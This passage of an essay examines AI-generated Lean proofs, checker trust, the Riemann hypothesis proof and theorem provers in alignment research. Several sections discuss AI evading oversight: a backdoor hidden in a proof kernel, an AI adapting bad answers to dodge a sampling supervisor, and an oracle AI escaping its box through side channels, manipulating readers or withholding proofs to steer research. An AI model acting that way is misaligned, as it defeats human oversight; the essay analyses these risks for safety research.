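The theorem also assumes that set theory is free of contradictions. An assumption like this is unavoidable, because Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Earlier work by Benjamin Werner and Carneiro had shown that Lean's logic is consistent exactly when the standard axioms of set theory, known as ZFC, are consistent together with an axiom that there are infinitely many "strongly inaccessible" cardinals. These are infinite sizes so large that ZFC cannot prove they exist. Lorenzo Bresolin and Mamino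 (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, proved a closer match. Lean can prove a claim about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers, which covers a great deal of mathematics, exactly when those axioms can.

For some theorems, a valid Lean proof shows that the theorem is true as long as Lean's logic is consistent. The Riemann hypothesis, for example, is equivalent to a claim about whole numbers that, if false, has a counterexample a computer could confirm in a finite calculation. If the hypothesis were false, Lean could disprove it by carrying out that calculation, so a valid Lean proof of it would mean that Lean's logic is inconsistent. For more complicated claims, one also has to believe that the axioms are true.

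### Thomas Hales's doubts

Thomas Hales formalized his own proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, with a team that put in about 20 person-years of work. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales 2026), a guest post of 9 October on Terence Tao's blog, he writes that he cares about the consistency of mathematics and its unparalleled reliability in support of science and civilization. He is not much worried about Lean's logic, which is a kind of type theory. Werner (1997) showed how to translate mathematics from set theory into type theory and back, which can give some reassurance to mathematicians who grew up with set theory.

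According to Huxiu's *陶哲轩在“害怕”什么？* (2026), a Chinese press article about the post, Hales asks how anyone can show that an AI that searched Lean's kernel for bugs or repaired them left no hidden flaw or backdoor behind. He does not deny that AI has great potential for producing formal proofs, but he asks whether mathematicians still have a firm enough basis for judging the whole chain when AI systems both write the proofs and help maintain the program that checks them.

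Verified checkers appeared in Lean six days later, and they address part of this problem. A backdoor in con-leche's algorithm that let false theorems through would contradict a machine-checked theorem, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote the algorithm. Someone still has to read the correctness theorem to confirm that it guarantees what users want, and trust whatever checked its proof. Con-leche is itself close to the kind of delegation that worries Hales, since Breitner decided what the checker had to guarantee and Claude wrote the program and the proof.

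### Checking the Riemann hypothesis in a day

Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis tested all of this on 20 November. It had 17 million lines in 175,187 modules, or separate files. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) logs the checks that Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran that day with the help of Claude Code.

All the modules compiled without errors, and the main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms. Sutherland also confirmed that 8,322 compiled Mathlib files matched the official copies byte for byte, which ruled out tampering with the library's definitions.

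To check the statement, the community wrote a separate file that imported only Mathlib and stated the Riemann hypothesis with `sorry` in place of a proof. Mathlib's version says that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither a negative even number nor 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. The hypothesis has always excluded the well-known zeros at the negative even numbers. The formal statement also excludes 1, where the function has no value in ordinary mathematics. Two separately written tools, the Lean FRO's comparator and a comparison mode in con-leche, confirmed that Alpöge had proved this exact statement.

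The kernels then worked on an export of the proof, which took up about 62 gigabytes as plain data. A large proof can contain hostile code, but the export contains no code to run. By 22:05 UTC, Sutherland had these results:

| Checker | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Official kernel, on the compiled modules | Accepted all 175,187 | Finished at about 18:17 UTC |
| Official kernel, on the export | Still running | Uses only one thread |
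| nanoda, on the export | Accepted | 28 minutes on 80 threads |
| con-leche, newest version, on the export | Accepted | 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 threads |
| lean4lean, on the compiled modules | Accepted all 175,187, five of them only with a higher limit on steps | Finished at about 21:55 UTC |
| con-leche and con-ron, versions shipped with Lean 4.36.0 | Declined | Not applicable |

The two shipped versions declined the proof because they did not support one kind of definition it uses. This was the right way to fail, since a checker that accepted proofs with unsupported definitions could let a false theorem through.

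The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) followed at 13:55 UTC the next day. In it, the communities answered yes to each of Buzzard's four questions and declared full confidence in the proof. By then dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same export, and the kernels that had accepted the proof included the official one, con-leche, con-ron and several by outside programmers in different languages.

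Claude found the proof with Alpöge, wrote con-leche and helped Sutherland run the checks. Its involvement matters less than it might seem to, because nanoda and the official kernel are older programs by other people, and anyone could repeat the checks. Sutherland published the exports with their digital fingerprints so others could confirm they had the same files. The quickest check needs about 50 gigabytes of memory, which a university department could provide.

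The speed owed a lot to circumstances that a delegated lemma will not have. Mathlib already contained a vetted statement of the hypothesis, and many people wanted the answer badly enough to lend their computers. The author of an ordinary lemma may be the only person who ever checks it, but can run the same tools, which need little computing power to check a few thousand lines.

Very large projects are harder to check. de Moura mentions a repository of more than 50 million lines and proposals for mathematical libraries of over a billion, and says that the current method of exporting everything to outside kernels will not work at that size. The Lean FRO is working on more compact exports and on ways to recheck only what has changed.

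### What one still has to trust

After all these checks, the user still has to trust that set theory with its extra axiom is consistent, that at least one kernel lacks the flaw a prover might have found, and that the computers ran the checks correctly. The comparator's guarantee also depends on its sandbox and the operating system it runs on. The documentation warns of a vulnerability in the current sandbox and includes a command that guards against it. Running the final checks on a second machine, on an export someone else produced, reduces this dependence.

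Most people who believe a Lean proof have done none of this. In Proofs and Prompts, Benjamin Friedman says he believes theorems that Lean has verified, but that this is basically an appeal to authority. Most mathematicians likewise accepted the Riemann hypothesis in November because the Lean community vouched for it. But this authority is unusually easy to test, because a skeptic can download the export and run a different checker or write a new one.

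A researcher who delegates a lemma should probably worry more about errors in its formal statement than about bugs in the kernel. The bugs of 2026 were serious, but exploiting them took deliberate effort, and people fixed the known ones quickly. Wrong formal statements turn up even in carefully reviewed collections, and any kernel would accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

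## What is a proof worth if no human has understood it?

Mathematicians use a proof both to know that a theorem is true and to get ideas for proving other things. If several proof-checking kernels accept a proof, people can rely on it without reading it, but they still have to read it to learn from it.

A problem from the 1983 International Mathematical Olympiad shows the difference. If a, b and c are the sides of a triangle, the task is to prove that a²b(a − b) + b²c(b − c) + c²a(c − a) is never negative. Macbeth (2025), in *Proofs and the tools they use*, a talk about Lean proofs written by AI, compared an AI's solution with her own, which starts from a different expression:

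(a + b − c)(c + a − b)(c − a)² + (b + c − a)(a + b − c)(a − b)² + (c + a − b)(b + c − a)(b − c)²

Any two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, so every factor here is either positive or a square, and the total can't be negative. Multiplying it out and halving it gives the expression in the problem.

Lean accepts either solution, but someone who reads Macbeth's can learn more than the problem asks for. The expression is zero only when all three sides are equal. The proof uses the fact that the sides form a triangle only to make the factors positive, so the claim might fail for other numbers, and it does for a = 6, b = 1 and c = 4, where the expression equals −24.

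Macbeth worried about what would happen to mathematical understanding if people could get proofs of lemmas on demand. The AI systems she looked at had learned only to produce proofs, with no reward for short or clear ones.

### Three results on one day

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge and his collaborators released three results obtained with a lot of help from AI. Tao (2026) listed them from most to least "digested" in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*.

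The most thoroughly digested proof was about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. It shows that a smooth flow can break down in finite time with no outside force acting on it. Alpöge, Tristan Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu had written a human-readable version and also had a Lean version.

The same claim followed for the Navier–Stokes equations, which include friction. (OpenAI's September result had allowed an outside force.) Tao could see the general strategy, which was to find an approximate solution numerically and then prove that an exact one exists nearby. But he thought the paper needed more work to count as a proper, professionally written proof.

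The least understood proof was that of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, for which Alpöge released only Lean code. At first glance, Tao thought the argument used the full power of modern work on the Langlands program, a set of deep links between number theory and the study of symmetry. He expected mathematicians to need some time to understand it, but noted that they at least had a human author to ask. Alpöge, however, had announced the proof before mastering much of the mathematics in it.

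Alpöge said he published only code because the written version had passed 250,000 pages and would be inappropriate to post. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge admitted on X the following Monday that this number was a joke and that the real length is 60,000 pages. Alpöge added that most of it was probably unnecessary. His reason for not posting it still holds, since nobody is going to read 60,000 pages either.

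In 2023, Alex Kontorovich imagined an AI producing a million-line, incomprehensible proof of the Riemann hypothesis in *Notes on a Path to AI Assistance in Mathematical Reasoning*. He called this a nightmare, because people like him would spend the rest of their lives trying to understand the proof, but he considered it distant science fiction. The real proof arrived three years later and was 17 times as long. In a footnote, he wondered whether another AI might digest such a proof and explain it to people, which is roughly what mathematicians tried next.

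### Twelve days of explaining

Readers soon worked out the outline of the argument. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide, divides it into 14 components, with most of the difficulty in one estimate, an upper bound on certain sums over the primes. If the zeta function had a zero to the right of the critical line, these sums would sometimes exceed the bound, so there is no such zero. The nontrivial zeros are symmetric about the line, so none of them lie to the left either.

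The number theorist Michael Rubinstein posted a 164-page explanation the day after the announcement and a 265-page version the day after that, written with three AI systems. His guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), derives the Riemann hypothesis from the upper bound. But as Rubinstein acknowledges, it only reduces the bound to thirteen hypotheses in classical language and proves none of them outright.

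On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, published a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. It passed all of Rubinstein's checks the next day. Sernau's team also made a 300,000-line edition for readers, so the shortest version of a proof is not necessarily the clearest. A week later *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) presented a short derivation that builds on Sernau's and Rubinstein's work. It too leaves an arithmetic bound unproved.

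Rubinstein and Holtz both explain why a bound on the primes implies the hypothesis, but a reader who wants to know why the bound holds still has to read the Lean code. In the past, an explanation with this gap would have been an unfinished proof. Here the kernels have already checked the missing part, so people can study the argument in any order.

It helped that the theorem was famous. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of mathematicians crowding into a Cambridge lecture theater on 1 December to hear Thorne talk about the proof. No such crowd will gather for a lemma in a working paper. If its author wants an explanation, they will have to get one from the AI or work it out alone.

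The unit distance proof is better evidence that people can learn from an AI's proof, because Will Sawin and others used it to prove new results. Avigad and colleagues single out this proof, along with Claude's earlier work on the zeros of the zeta function, as AI mathematics that contributed to understanding and that others built on. In both cases people had a written argument to start from.

Starting from Lean code alone can be much harder. In February the company Math, Inc. used AI to formalize Maryna Viazovska's proofs about packing spheres in high dimensions, which a group of volunteers was already formalizing. The volunteers tried to clean up the company's code, but according to Avigad and colleagues they found it easier to throw it away and do the work properly, still with plenty of help from AI. Sernau's rewrite of the Riemann proof suggests that AI can now do much more of the cleaning,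 though his team had the advantage of working at the company whose model wrote the original.

### Is correctness enough?

In *After Math*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) distinguish a logical notion of proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible one, which gives people ideas they can grasp and use. The two used to go together because no mathematician could write an enormously complicated proof without first understanding its main ideas. AI systems can now produce the logical kind alone. The philosophers argue that a real solution to a mathematical problem needs both.

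They are just as concerned about proofs that people can read but nobody has checked. For example, on the same day as Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Torres reports that within about eight hours several people had used AI models to find problems in it.

Thomas Hales comes closest to the view that verified correctness is enough, because he values mathematics for its consistency and reliability. The Unique Games Conjecture supports him, since theorists built on it for two decades before it was proved, and OpenAI's proof secured their results whether or not anyone had read it. The Lean and Mathlib communities likewise declared full confidence in the Riemann proof because it passed the checks.

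Benjamin Friedman accepts that theorems verified in Lean are true, but he calls trusting Lean an appeal to authority. He argues in *Proofs and Prompts* that he doesn't *know* a theorem is true until he has studied it and convinced himself. He thinks mathematicians develop intuition by trying to doubt claims. If you try to picture a straight line crossing a circle at three points, you will fail, and you will come away with a feeling for why two is the limit. Friedman once described a problem to a famous mathematician, who saw in a single conversation which assumptions it would need, something Friedman and his advisor had taken months to work out. A theorist who delegates every lemma may never develop this judgment, and will still need it, because delegation leaves the choice of assumptions to people.

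After OpenAI's October release, some AI enthusiasts wanted to formalize all of mathematics immediately. Avigad and his co-authors, who include Kevin Buzzard, are sympathetic to the goal but object to rushing it. They say that a formal proof isn't worth much if nobody uses it, and that Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem probably has little ongoing value because nobody seriously doubted the theorem. They fear that, at worst, a rushed effort would spend millions of dollars on libraries that nobody uses, discourage good research and set the field back by decades.

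This objection is weaker for delegated lemmas, because the researcher usually doesn't know whether the lemma is true, and finding out is useful even if the code is ugly. Avigad and colleagues themselves say that Lean played a key role in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, since the written proof was mostly incomprehensible. Their warning matters more for definitions. A badly written proof does no harm inside a finished lemma, but if an AI writes clumsy definitions, every later lemma will have to use them.

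An answer without an explanation can also make a problem less useful to everyone else. In September, five days before OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, Tao (2026) warned on Mastodon that an AI solution might "contaminate" the problem as a source of further advances. The answer alone would have little practical effect, because engineers and weather forecasters already know how well their simulations work. Mathematicians wanted the ideas they expected a solution to require.

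In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis attributes the problem to how mathematicians earn credit. After leaving academia to found a startup, he announced a theorem on the last slide of a talk and never wrote down the proof. He now thinks this was a mistake, because claiming the result removed the incentive for anyone else to write it up. AI companies can remove that incentive for famous problems on a much larger scale. But this matters little for a researcher's own lemma, since usually nobody else was trying to prove it.

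### Lemmas in an unfinished theory

If the definitions are settled and the larger argument uses a lemma only as a premise, a researcher can leave the proof unread. Nobody needed to study the 29,511 theorems inside the Fermat proof. In a theory that is still being developed, though, people often learn what the definitions should be from how a proof works or where it fails.

Leonhard Euler noticed in the eighteenth century that for ordinary solids with flat faces, such as cubes and pyramids, the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is 2. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. The formula fails for a cube with a smaller cube hollowed out of its middle, which gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. If a researcher had asked an AI to prove or disprove the formula for all solids with flat faces, the AI might have returned this counterexample. The researcher could then have excluded hollow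 solids and asked again, and the AI might have returned a square picture frame, which gives 0.

Each counterexample would show that the definition was too broad, but not what to replace it with. Augustin-Louis Cauchy's proof of the formula suggests a better one. It removes one face, flattens the rest of the surface onto a plane and does the counting there. Neither the hollow cube nor the picture frame can be flattened this way. So a better definition would require that the surface can be flattened once a face is removed, which rules out both solids and many others.

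The same thing can happen with a lemma about AI oversight. The theorem about a supervisor who samples an AI's answers, at least a fraction ε of them bad, assumes that the draws are independent. Its proof multiplies the chances of missing a bad answer on each draw. A reader of the proof can see that full independence isn't necessary. The multiplication works as long as each draw has at least an ε chance of finding a bad answer, even if all earlier draws missed.

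The theorem therefore also covers an AI that watches the supervisor and changes which answers are bad after every draw, provided it can't predict the next draw and the share of bad answers never falls below ε. This is more useful, because a system trying to avoid detection might well behave this way. An AI could have proved the stronger version just as easily, but someone would have had to think to ask for it.

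Bessis says that the hard part of one of his best theorems was sensing that something like it ought to be true and finding concepts that made it easy to express, rather than proving it or stating it exactly. He quotes Peter Scholze, who cares most about definitions but thinks it is impossible to find the right ones by pure thought, so one has to find problems where progress requires a new concept. If an AI solves such a problem and nobody reads the solution, the concept may remain unnoticed in the code.

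Even a wrong proof can supply ideas. *Epistemic Value of Proof*, a philosophy paper, argues that correctness is neither sufficient nor necessary for a proof to have epistemic value. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four color theorem had a fatal gap, which Percy Heawood found eleven years later. Heawood used Kempe's method to prove that five colors are always enough, and Appel and Haken developed it further in the 1970s. Lean would have rejected Kempe's proof, and a researcher who asks an AI only for finished proofs would never see an attempt like it. It is therefore worth asking for failed attempts too, with a note of where each one failed.

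In 2023, Kontorovich had a more modest hope that a mathematician could ask a model about a lemma in ordinary language, and the model would go back and forth with Lean before replying with an account of what it could prove and a formal certificate. This is now possible, so a researcher can rely on the certificate at once and read the account later if the definitions start to look wrong. The account may not match the Lean proof, as happened with Navier–Stokes, so any new idea taken from it needs its own check. This takes little effort, because the researcher can state the idea as another lemma and delegate it.

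## Would a machine that proves any stated theorem speed up alignment research?

Suppose an AI could prove every provable lemma, nobody made mistakes in formal statements, and the proof checker's kernel had no bugs. Alignment theorists would still have to think of the lemmas, so the speedup would depend on how much of their time now goes into proofs. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first AI alignment researchers and a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thought that share was close to zero at MIRI.

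### A box that only proves theorems

His argument is in Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, a dialogue for an online encyclopedia. Alice thinks that an oracle AI, a design limited to answering questions, would be much safer than one that can act. Bob keeps finding ways for it to do harm, and Alice keeps adding restrictions:

| Alice's restriction | Bob's objection |
|---|---|
| The AI only answers questions | Its goals may still come out wrong, and it is less useful than an AI that can act |
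| It sits in a sealed chamber on the Moon, with one radio link for its answers | It might send other signals through the currents in its own circuits |
| It runs inside three layers of simulation and knows nothing about its hardware | It can manipulate the people who read its answers |
| Nobody tells it about people | It may deduce a lot from its own code |
| It gives answers of only a few bits | It can send information through the timing of its answers |
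| People control the timing | It is hard to see what anyone could do with a few bits |

Alice suggests asking the AI which of two policies would do more to get the world out of danger from AI. Bob replies that if the AI's goals are wrong, any answer could steer the future toward a hostile AI. In Alice's final design, people fix a theorem in advance and the AI tries to prove it from ZF, the standard axioms of set theory without the axiom of choice. A verifier checks the proof and outputs 0 or 1. Thermite then destroys the verifier. Bob agrees that this might work, but says the system is now useless.

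The policy question and the theorem each produce one bit, but nobody can check the AI's advice about policy. With a theorem, the AI cannot get a 1 for a statement that has no proof. It can only withhold a proof that exists, which a reader's comment on the page points out could also cause trouble. Suppose a theorist submits 20 provable lemmas, ten for each of two approaches to oversight. An AI could steer the theorist toward the worse approach by proving its ten lemmas and withholding proofs of the other ten. The theorist can guard against this by treating a 0 as no evidence, or by giving the unproved lemmas to a different AI.

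Another comment compares the box to a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. The comparison works because a formula can express the claim that some string of a given length is a valid proof of a given statement. It also suggests that the box could find objects as well as confirm conjectures. A theorist who wanted a training rule with a certain formal property could ask whether any rule of 1,000 bits has it, then whether one starting with 1 does, and so on. After about 1,000 questions the theorist would have the whole rule. But if many rules had the property, the AI could choose among them by withholding proofs, and regain some of the influence Alice had tried to take away.

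The AI provers of 2026 are much less confined than Alice's box. They return the proof itself and often an explanation. Levent Alpöge and Claude also traded ideas as they worked on the Riemann hypothesis. This makes the provers more useful, because people can learn from what they return, but it also gives them many more ways to influence their users.

Bob calls the box useless because people at MIRI almost never knew exactly which theorem they wanted without also knowing whether it followed from the axioms. When they did, the gap lasted perhaps a week. He says that if the box had always been available, some fields of mathematics would be decades ahead, but MIRI's would be only "a week or a month ahead", because most of its work was thinking up theorems. Alice then proposes letting the AI suggest theorems too, for example about a tiling agent, an AI that can build successors without losing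 its goals. Bob refuses, because the AI could slip a dangerous trick into the design of future AIs.

Bob's estimate is an insider's impression of one institute, MIRI. It worked mainly on agent foundations, the theory of idealized agents, where definitions are unusually unsettled. According to *Deconfusion*, a short text on the field, its researchers have strong intuitions that certain formal objects should be definable but are still too confused to define them. A prover can't use these intuitions until someone turns them into formal statements.

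The blog post *A List of things I might do with a Proof Oracle* tries to show that a very strong prover would help anyway. Unlike Alice's machine, the one it imagines also turns informal problems into formal ones. One of the 20 requests is to prove the Collatz conjecture, which is easy to state. Another is to solve the alignment problem, where an AI counts as aligned if a simulation of all living humans, with infinite time to study the world the AI created, would agree that it is aligned.

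Readers objected that most of the requests were not clear true-or-false statements, and that turning them into such statements would take more than a theorem prover's skills. One reader thought the request for a provably helpful, harmless and honest chatbot was the most approachable, but pointed out that someone would first have to formalize those three words. The blogger estimated that two or three of the 20 requests were practical in the near term.

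### If one proof could save the world

Richard Ngo, a more optimistic alignment researcher than Yudkowsky, returned to the subject with him in an online conversation on 5 September 2021. Ngo asked whether Yudkowsky's picture of intelligence ruled out AIs that make dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone. Yudkowsky said that it ruled out very little, and that if somebody showed him a way to save the world by outputting a machine-readable proof of one stated theorem, he "would pivot there" at once.

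He gave the example of aliens who would trade a safe superintelligence for a proof of the ABC conjecture, a claim about the prime factors of three numbers a, b and c with a + b = c. People could then try to build a system that memorizes a huge number of shallow proof patterns through self-play and searches very widely. He thought such a system might find the proof without understanding mathematics as deeply as people do, though he was not sure.

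But Yudkowsky did not know of any theorem whose proof would save the world, and he thought outputting proofs was very far from solving alignment. Ngo guessed that this was partly because a machine can check a proof, while people have to understand and judge a scientific answer. Yudkowsky added that science requires hypotheses about the real world, so the AI has to model the world, and that science often requires planning experiments too. He expected an AI that solved alignment to need two especially dangerous skills, writing AI code and modeling human psychology in detail. He accepted that a weaker AI would be safer, but kept asking how people would use it to save the world.

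*Pivotal acts from Math AIs*, a post that collects these remarks, suggests using a theorem-proving AI to earn over $100 billion and spending the money on an international organization that finds and stops dangerous AI research. A reader pointed out that these were two separate plans, one to make money and one to save the world with it. Neither plan involves proving anything about alignment.

Yudkowsky was asking whether a theorem prover could be the whole alignment plan, and by that standard, saving a theorist two weeks on a lemma doesn't count. Companies have since built provers for other reasons, so in 2026 alignment theorists only have to decide whether to use them, and a modest gain is enough to justify that.

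Among the provers that companies have built, AlphaProof came fairly close to the shallow system he described, but the general language models that have mostly replaced it also write software and hold conversations.

### What the Riemann proof changed

Alice's sample question was whether the Riemann hypothesis is provable in ZF. Alpöge's proof is in Lean, whose axioms are stronger than ZF, so it does not strictly settle her question, though it would be very surprising if the argument needed the stronger axioms.

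Bob had said that MIRI's mathematics did not depend on whether the hypothesis is true. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) points out that most mathematicians had assumed for decades that it was. So the proof gave alignment theorists no new premise, and they argued instead about what it showed about AI.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky's reaction. Yudkowsky called the hypothesis the one mathematical result that people had named in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. He expects the methods behind the proof to work for anything "you can definitely test", including making better AI. He compared the news to a private company announcing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15 percent. That uranium can't be used in a weapon yet, but the same process might soon produce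 uranium that can.

If he is right, the same progress could widen the gap between AI development and alignment theory. A developer can test a new training method by training a model and measuring what it can do, but no comparable test shows whether a definition of honesty is right. Alignment theorists could work twice as fast and still fall behind if AI developers worked four times as fast. Williams also considers the possibility that the ability to prove hard theorems doesn't carry over far beyond mathematics and coding, and that the same models might struggle to plan a wedding.

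*Riemann is Good News For Alignment* (Snider, 2026) presents the proof as a reason for hope. Snider agrees that AI is advancing very quickly, but finds it lucky that AIs became superhuman at research before they could act independently across the wider world. Claude worked persistently on a very hard problem, and as far as Snider knows, it did not try to cheat or persuade Alpöge to choose an easier one. An AI that can work through 175,000 Lean files might be able to do similar work in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks.

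The analogy is weaker than it looks because Lean would have rejected a false proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but no proof checker can confirm an explanation of a neural network. Claude's good behavior also mattered less because a machine checked the result.

A reader replied to Snider that the news is good only if robust alignment exists, and suspected that it might not. The reader feared that finding it could be considerably harder than proving P ≠ NP, the claim that some problems whose solutions are easy to check are hard to solve. If robust alignment is impossible, a prover might still help by proving that. But somebody would first have to define it precisely enough for a proof to mean anything.

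### A forecast from December 2024

In December 2024, the post *Theoretical Alignment's Second Chance* turned Yudkowsky's observation into practical advice. If AI is about to take over proving, proofs will stop being the bottleneck, and theorists should prepare by writing formal definitions and building banks of questions to give to good provers when they arrive. According to the post, those provers were only two or three months away.

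Good provers had not arrived by March 2025. In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, dynomight (2026) recalls that language models were "interesting toys" for serious mathematics in the summer of 2025 and could do useful things only from that autumn. According to Fortune (2026), AI first solved five of the six problems at an International Mathematical Olympiad in mid-2025, and those were competition problems with known answers. On *First Proof*, the score rose from two of ten questions in the organizers' own trials in February 2026 to seven of ten in June. In September, Litt (2026) described AI systems in *A beginning for mathematics* as "autonomously resolving major open questions".

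The forecast was therefore about a year too early. Most forecasters expected proofs too late, at least for famous problems. Mowshowitz reports that forecasters on Metaculus expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the 2040s as recently as July 2026, and around 2035 just before the announcement. According to Williams, Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

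The post's advice was sound, as an example from mathematics shows. Volunteers had already stated hundreds of Erdős's problems in Lean, so Google DeepMind could run its system on them as soon as the system was ready. In the spring of 2026, a theorist with 50 lemmas written down could have done something similar on a smaller scale.

It is less clear whether alignment theorists can write such a list. Bob would say they lack the ideas. Another explanation is that they had little reason to write down exact statements when nobody had time to prove them. Each explanation probably fits some parts of the field. The UK AISI's alignment team thinks there are enough well-defined problems for ten times as many theorists, while agent foundations still lacks many basic definitions. Some safety researchers have already begun handing work to AI. *Import AI 478* (Clark, 2026) reports that the startup Resolution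 had AI agents formalize a major theorem in geometry in about a week, for an estimated $135,000, to support its work on how models learn.

### How much faster?

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the share of time that theorists spend on proofs. The numbers are illustrations, not measurements. Call the share p. If proofs became free, a project that used to take a year would take 1 − p years, so theorists would work 1/(1 − p) times as fast:

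| Share of research time spent on proofs | Speed-up if proofs become free |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 1.1 times |
| 50 percent | 2 times |
| 80 percent | 5 times |

Computer engineers call this reasoning Amdahl's law. A better prover cannot raise the speed-up above these numbers, because the rest of the work takes as long as before.

Bob's estimate would put MIRI far below the first row. If the box had saved MIRI a month over ten years of work, p and the gain in speed would both have been less than 1 percent. Bessis describes a similar case, a theorem whose proof took only a few pages of fairly ordinary group theory once he had the preliminaries right.

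Other mathematicians spend more of their time on proofs. dynomight feels about 50 percent more productive with current AI, even though it can often do in minutes what used to take hours. If AI had cut the time spent on proofs to zero and changed nothing else, a 50 percent gain would mean that p was one third. That is a rough guess, because it relies on one person's impression, and AI also helps with other tasks and does not finish every proof. dynomight compares this to flying from London to Rome on a plane that goes ten times as fast, when the passenger still has to get to the airport and wait to board.

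The formula also shows that the gains are largest where proofs already take most of the time. Raising p from 10 to 20 percent increases the speed-up only from 1.1 to 1.25, but raising p from 80 to 90 percent doubles the speed-up from 5 to 10. Fields with settled definitions and a long list of stated problems probably have a high p, so a theorem-proving machine would probably help number theorists more than alignment theorists, as Bob predicted.

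### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that researchers would do the same projects, only faster. dynomight doubts this and offers batteries as a comparison. If batteries suddenly cost 1 percent as much, people would find new uses for them and might change the whole energy system.

Some mathematicians have already changed what they work on. Idrissi (2026) writes in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* that he has started working through years of notes on interesting questions he had put off. Tao told Quanta Magazine that mathematicians used to study one problem at a time, but can now solve thousands at once and "start doing statistical studies". A record of how mathematicians spent their time five years ago would have included neither kind of work.

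Alignment theorists could use such a machine to test definitions. Suppose a theorist has 40 candidate definitions and expects one of them to work. Stating each one takes a day, and proving enough about it to see whether it works takes nine. Testing them all by hand would take 400 days, so the theorist would probably try two or three and give up. With the machine, it would take 40 days. The theorist's current schedule may include almost no proving because the project looked too long to start, so a low p does not show that the machine would be of little use.

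The theorem about a supervisor who samples an AI's answers is a small example. It unrealistically assumes that the supervisor always recognizes a bad answer. A theorist might want to assume instead that the supervisor recognizes half of the bad answers, and could state this in two ways.

In the first version, the supervisor has a 50 percent chance of recognizing any bad answer, regardless of which answer it is or what happened on earlier draws. If at least a fraction ε of the answers are bad, the chance of finding none of them in k draws is at most (1 − ε/2)ᵏ. With one bad answer in a hundred and 300 draws, this bound is about 22 percent, compared with 5 percent for a perfect supervisor. The supervisor can make up for the difference by reading about twice as many answers.

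In the second version, the supervisor always recognizes half of the possible bad answers and always misses the other half. The supervised AI could then give only bad answers that the supervisor misses, so reading more answers would not help. A theorem-proving AI asked to prove or disprove the bound in both versions could, perhaps within an hour, prove it for the first and give a counterexample for the second. The theorist would learn that how often the supervisor makes mistakes matters less than whether the supervised AI can predict them. The theorem prover would have helped the theorist choose a definition without proposing anything itself.

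Fast testing is better at eliminating bad definitions than at suggesting good ones. A theorist with no candidates has nothing to test, and a definition can pass every test and still miss what people care about. An AI that also proposed definitions might remove this limit, but people would no longer choose all the statements. Häggström (2026), in *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, thinks that people who dismiss AI because it hasn't come up with a question comparable to the Riemann hypothesis are moving the goalposts.

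The formula also leaves out the work that delegation adds. If writing and checking formal statements, supervising the AI and studying its proofs take a share c of the original working time, the speed-up is 1/(1 − p + c). With p at 50 percent and c at 20 percent, the speed-up falls from 2 to about 1.4.

*Asking the Right Question* (2026) argues for formal methods on the grounds that checking a translation into Lean takes far less effort than checking hundreds of pages of proof. Prose proofs need more supervision. When a model gives Idrissi a promising argument, he asks two or three other models to find what is wrong with it, then reads it critically himself.

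Understanding the proofs may take the most time. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes Tao's call for mathematicians to put less emphasis on generating proofs and more on "proof digestion", which includes explaining and refereeing them. dynomight agrees that the need to understand limits how fast anyone can do mathematics, but still expects people could go a lot faster while staying involved.

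A theorist in a field with unsettled definitions is likely to have a small p and a large c. Mathlib will lack many of the concepts, so the theorist has to formalize them first, and again whenever they change. If p and c are both 10 percent, delegation saves no time. The theorist may do better to try out definitions with an AI in ordinary language first, and write formal statements only for the lemmas that remain.

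## What would a delegated lemma look like in the theory of AI debate?

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to train AI systems on tasks that people can't check directly. Two AIs argue about an answer, and a person decides which won. The method works only if the game rewards correct answers, and theorists have stated that claim precisely enough to prove it. Irving, now chief scientist of the UK AISI, wrote one version of the proof in Lean in 2023, when AI provers were too weak to do it for him.

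### Settling an argument by checking one step

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, imagine a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. The researcher writes a plan to find the studies, discard any with clear flaws, keep the randomized trials that measured exam results after at least six weeks, and analyze the rest. Only a person can judge whether a study has a clear flaw, and a long plan may need thousands of such judgments.

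The paper treats the plan as a computer program that can stop and ask a person a yes-or-no question. Complexity theorists call a black box that answers questions in this way an oracle, and each question is an oracle query. (This is unrelated to an oracle AI.)

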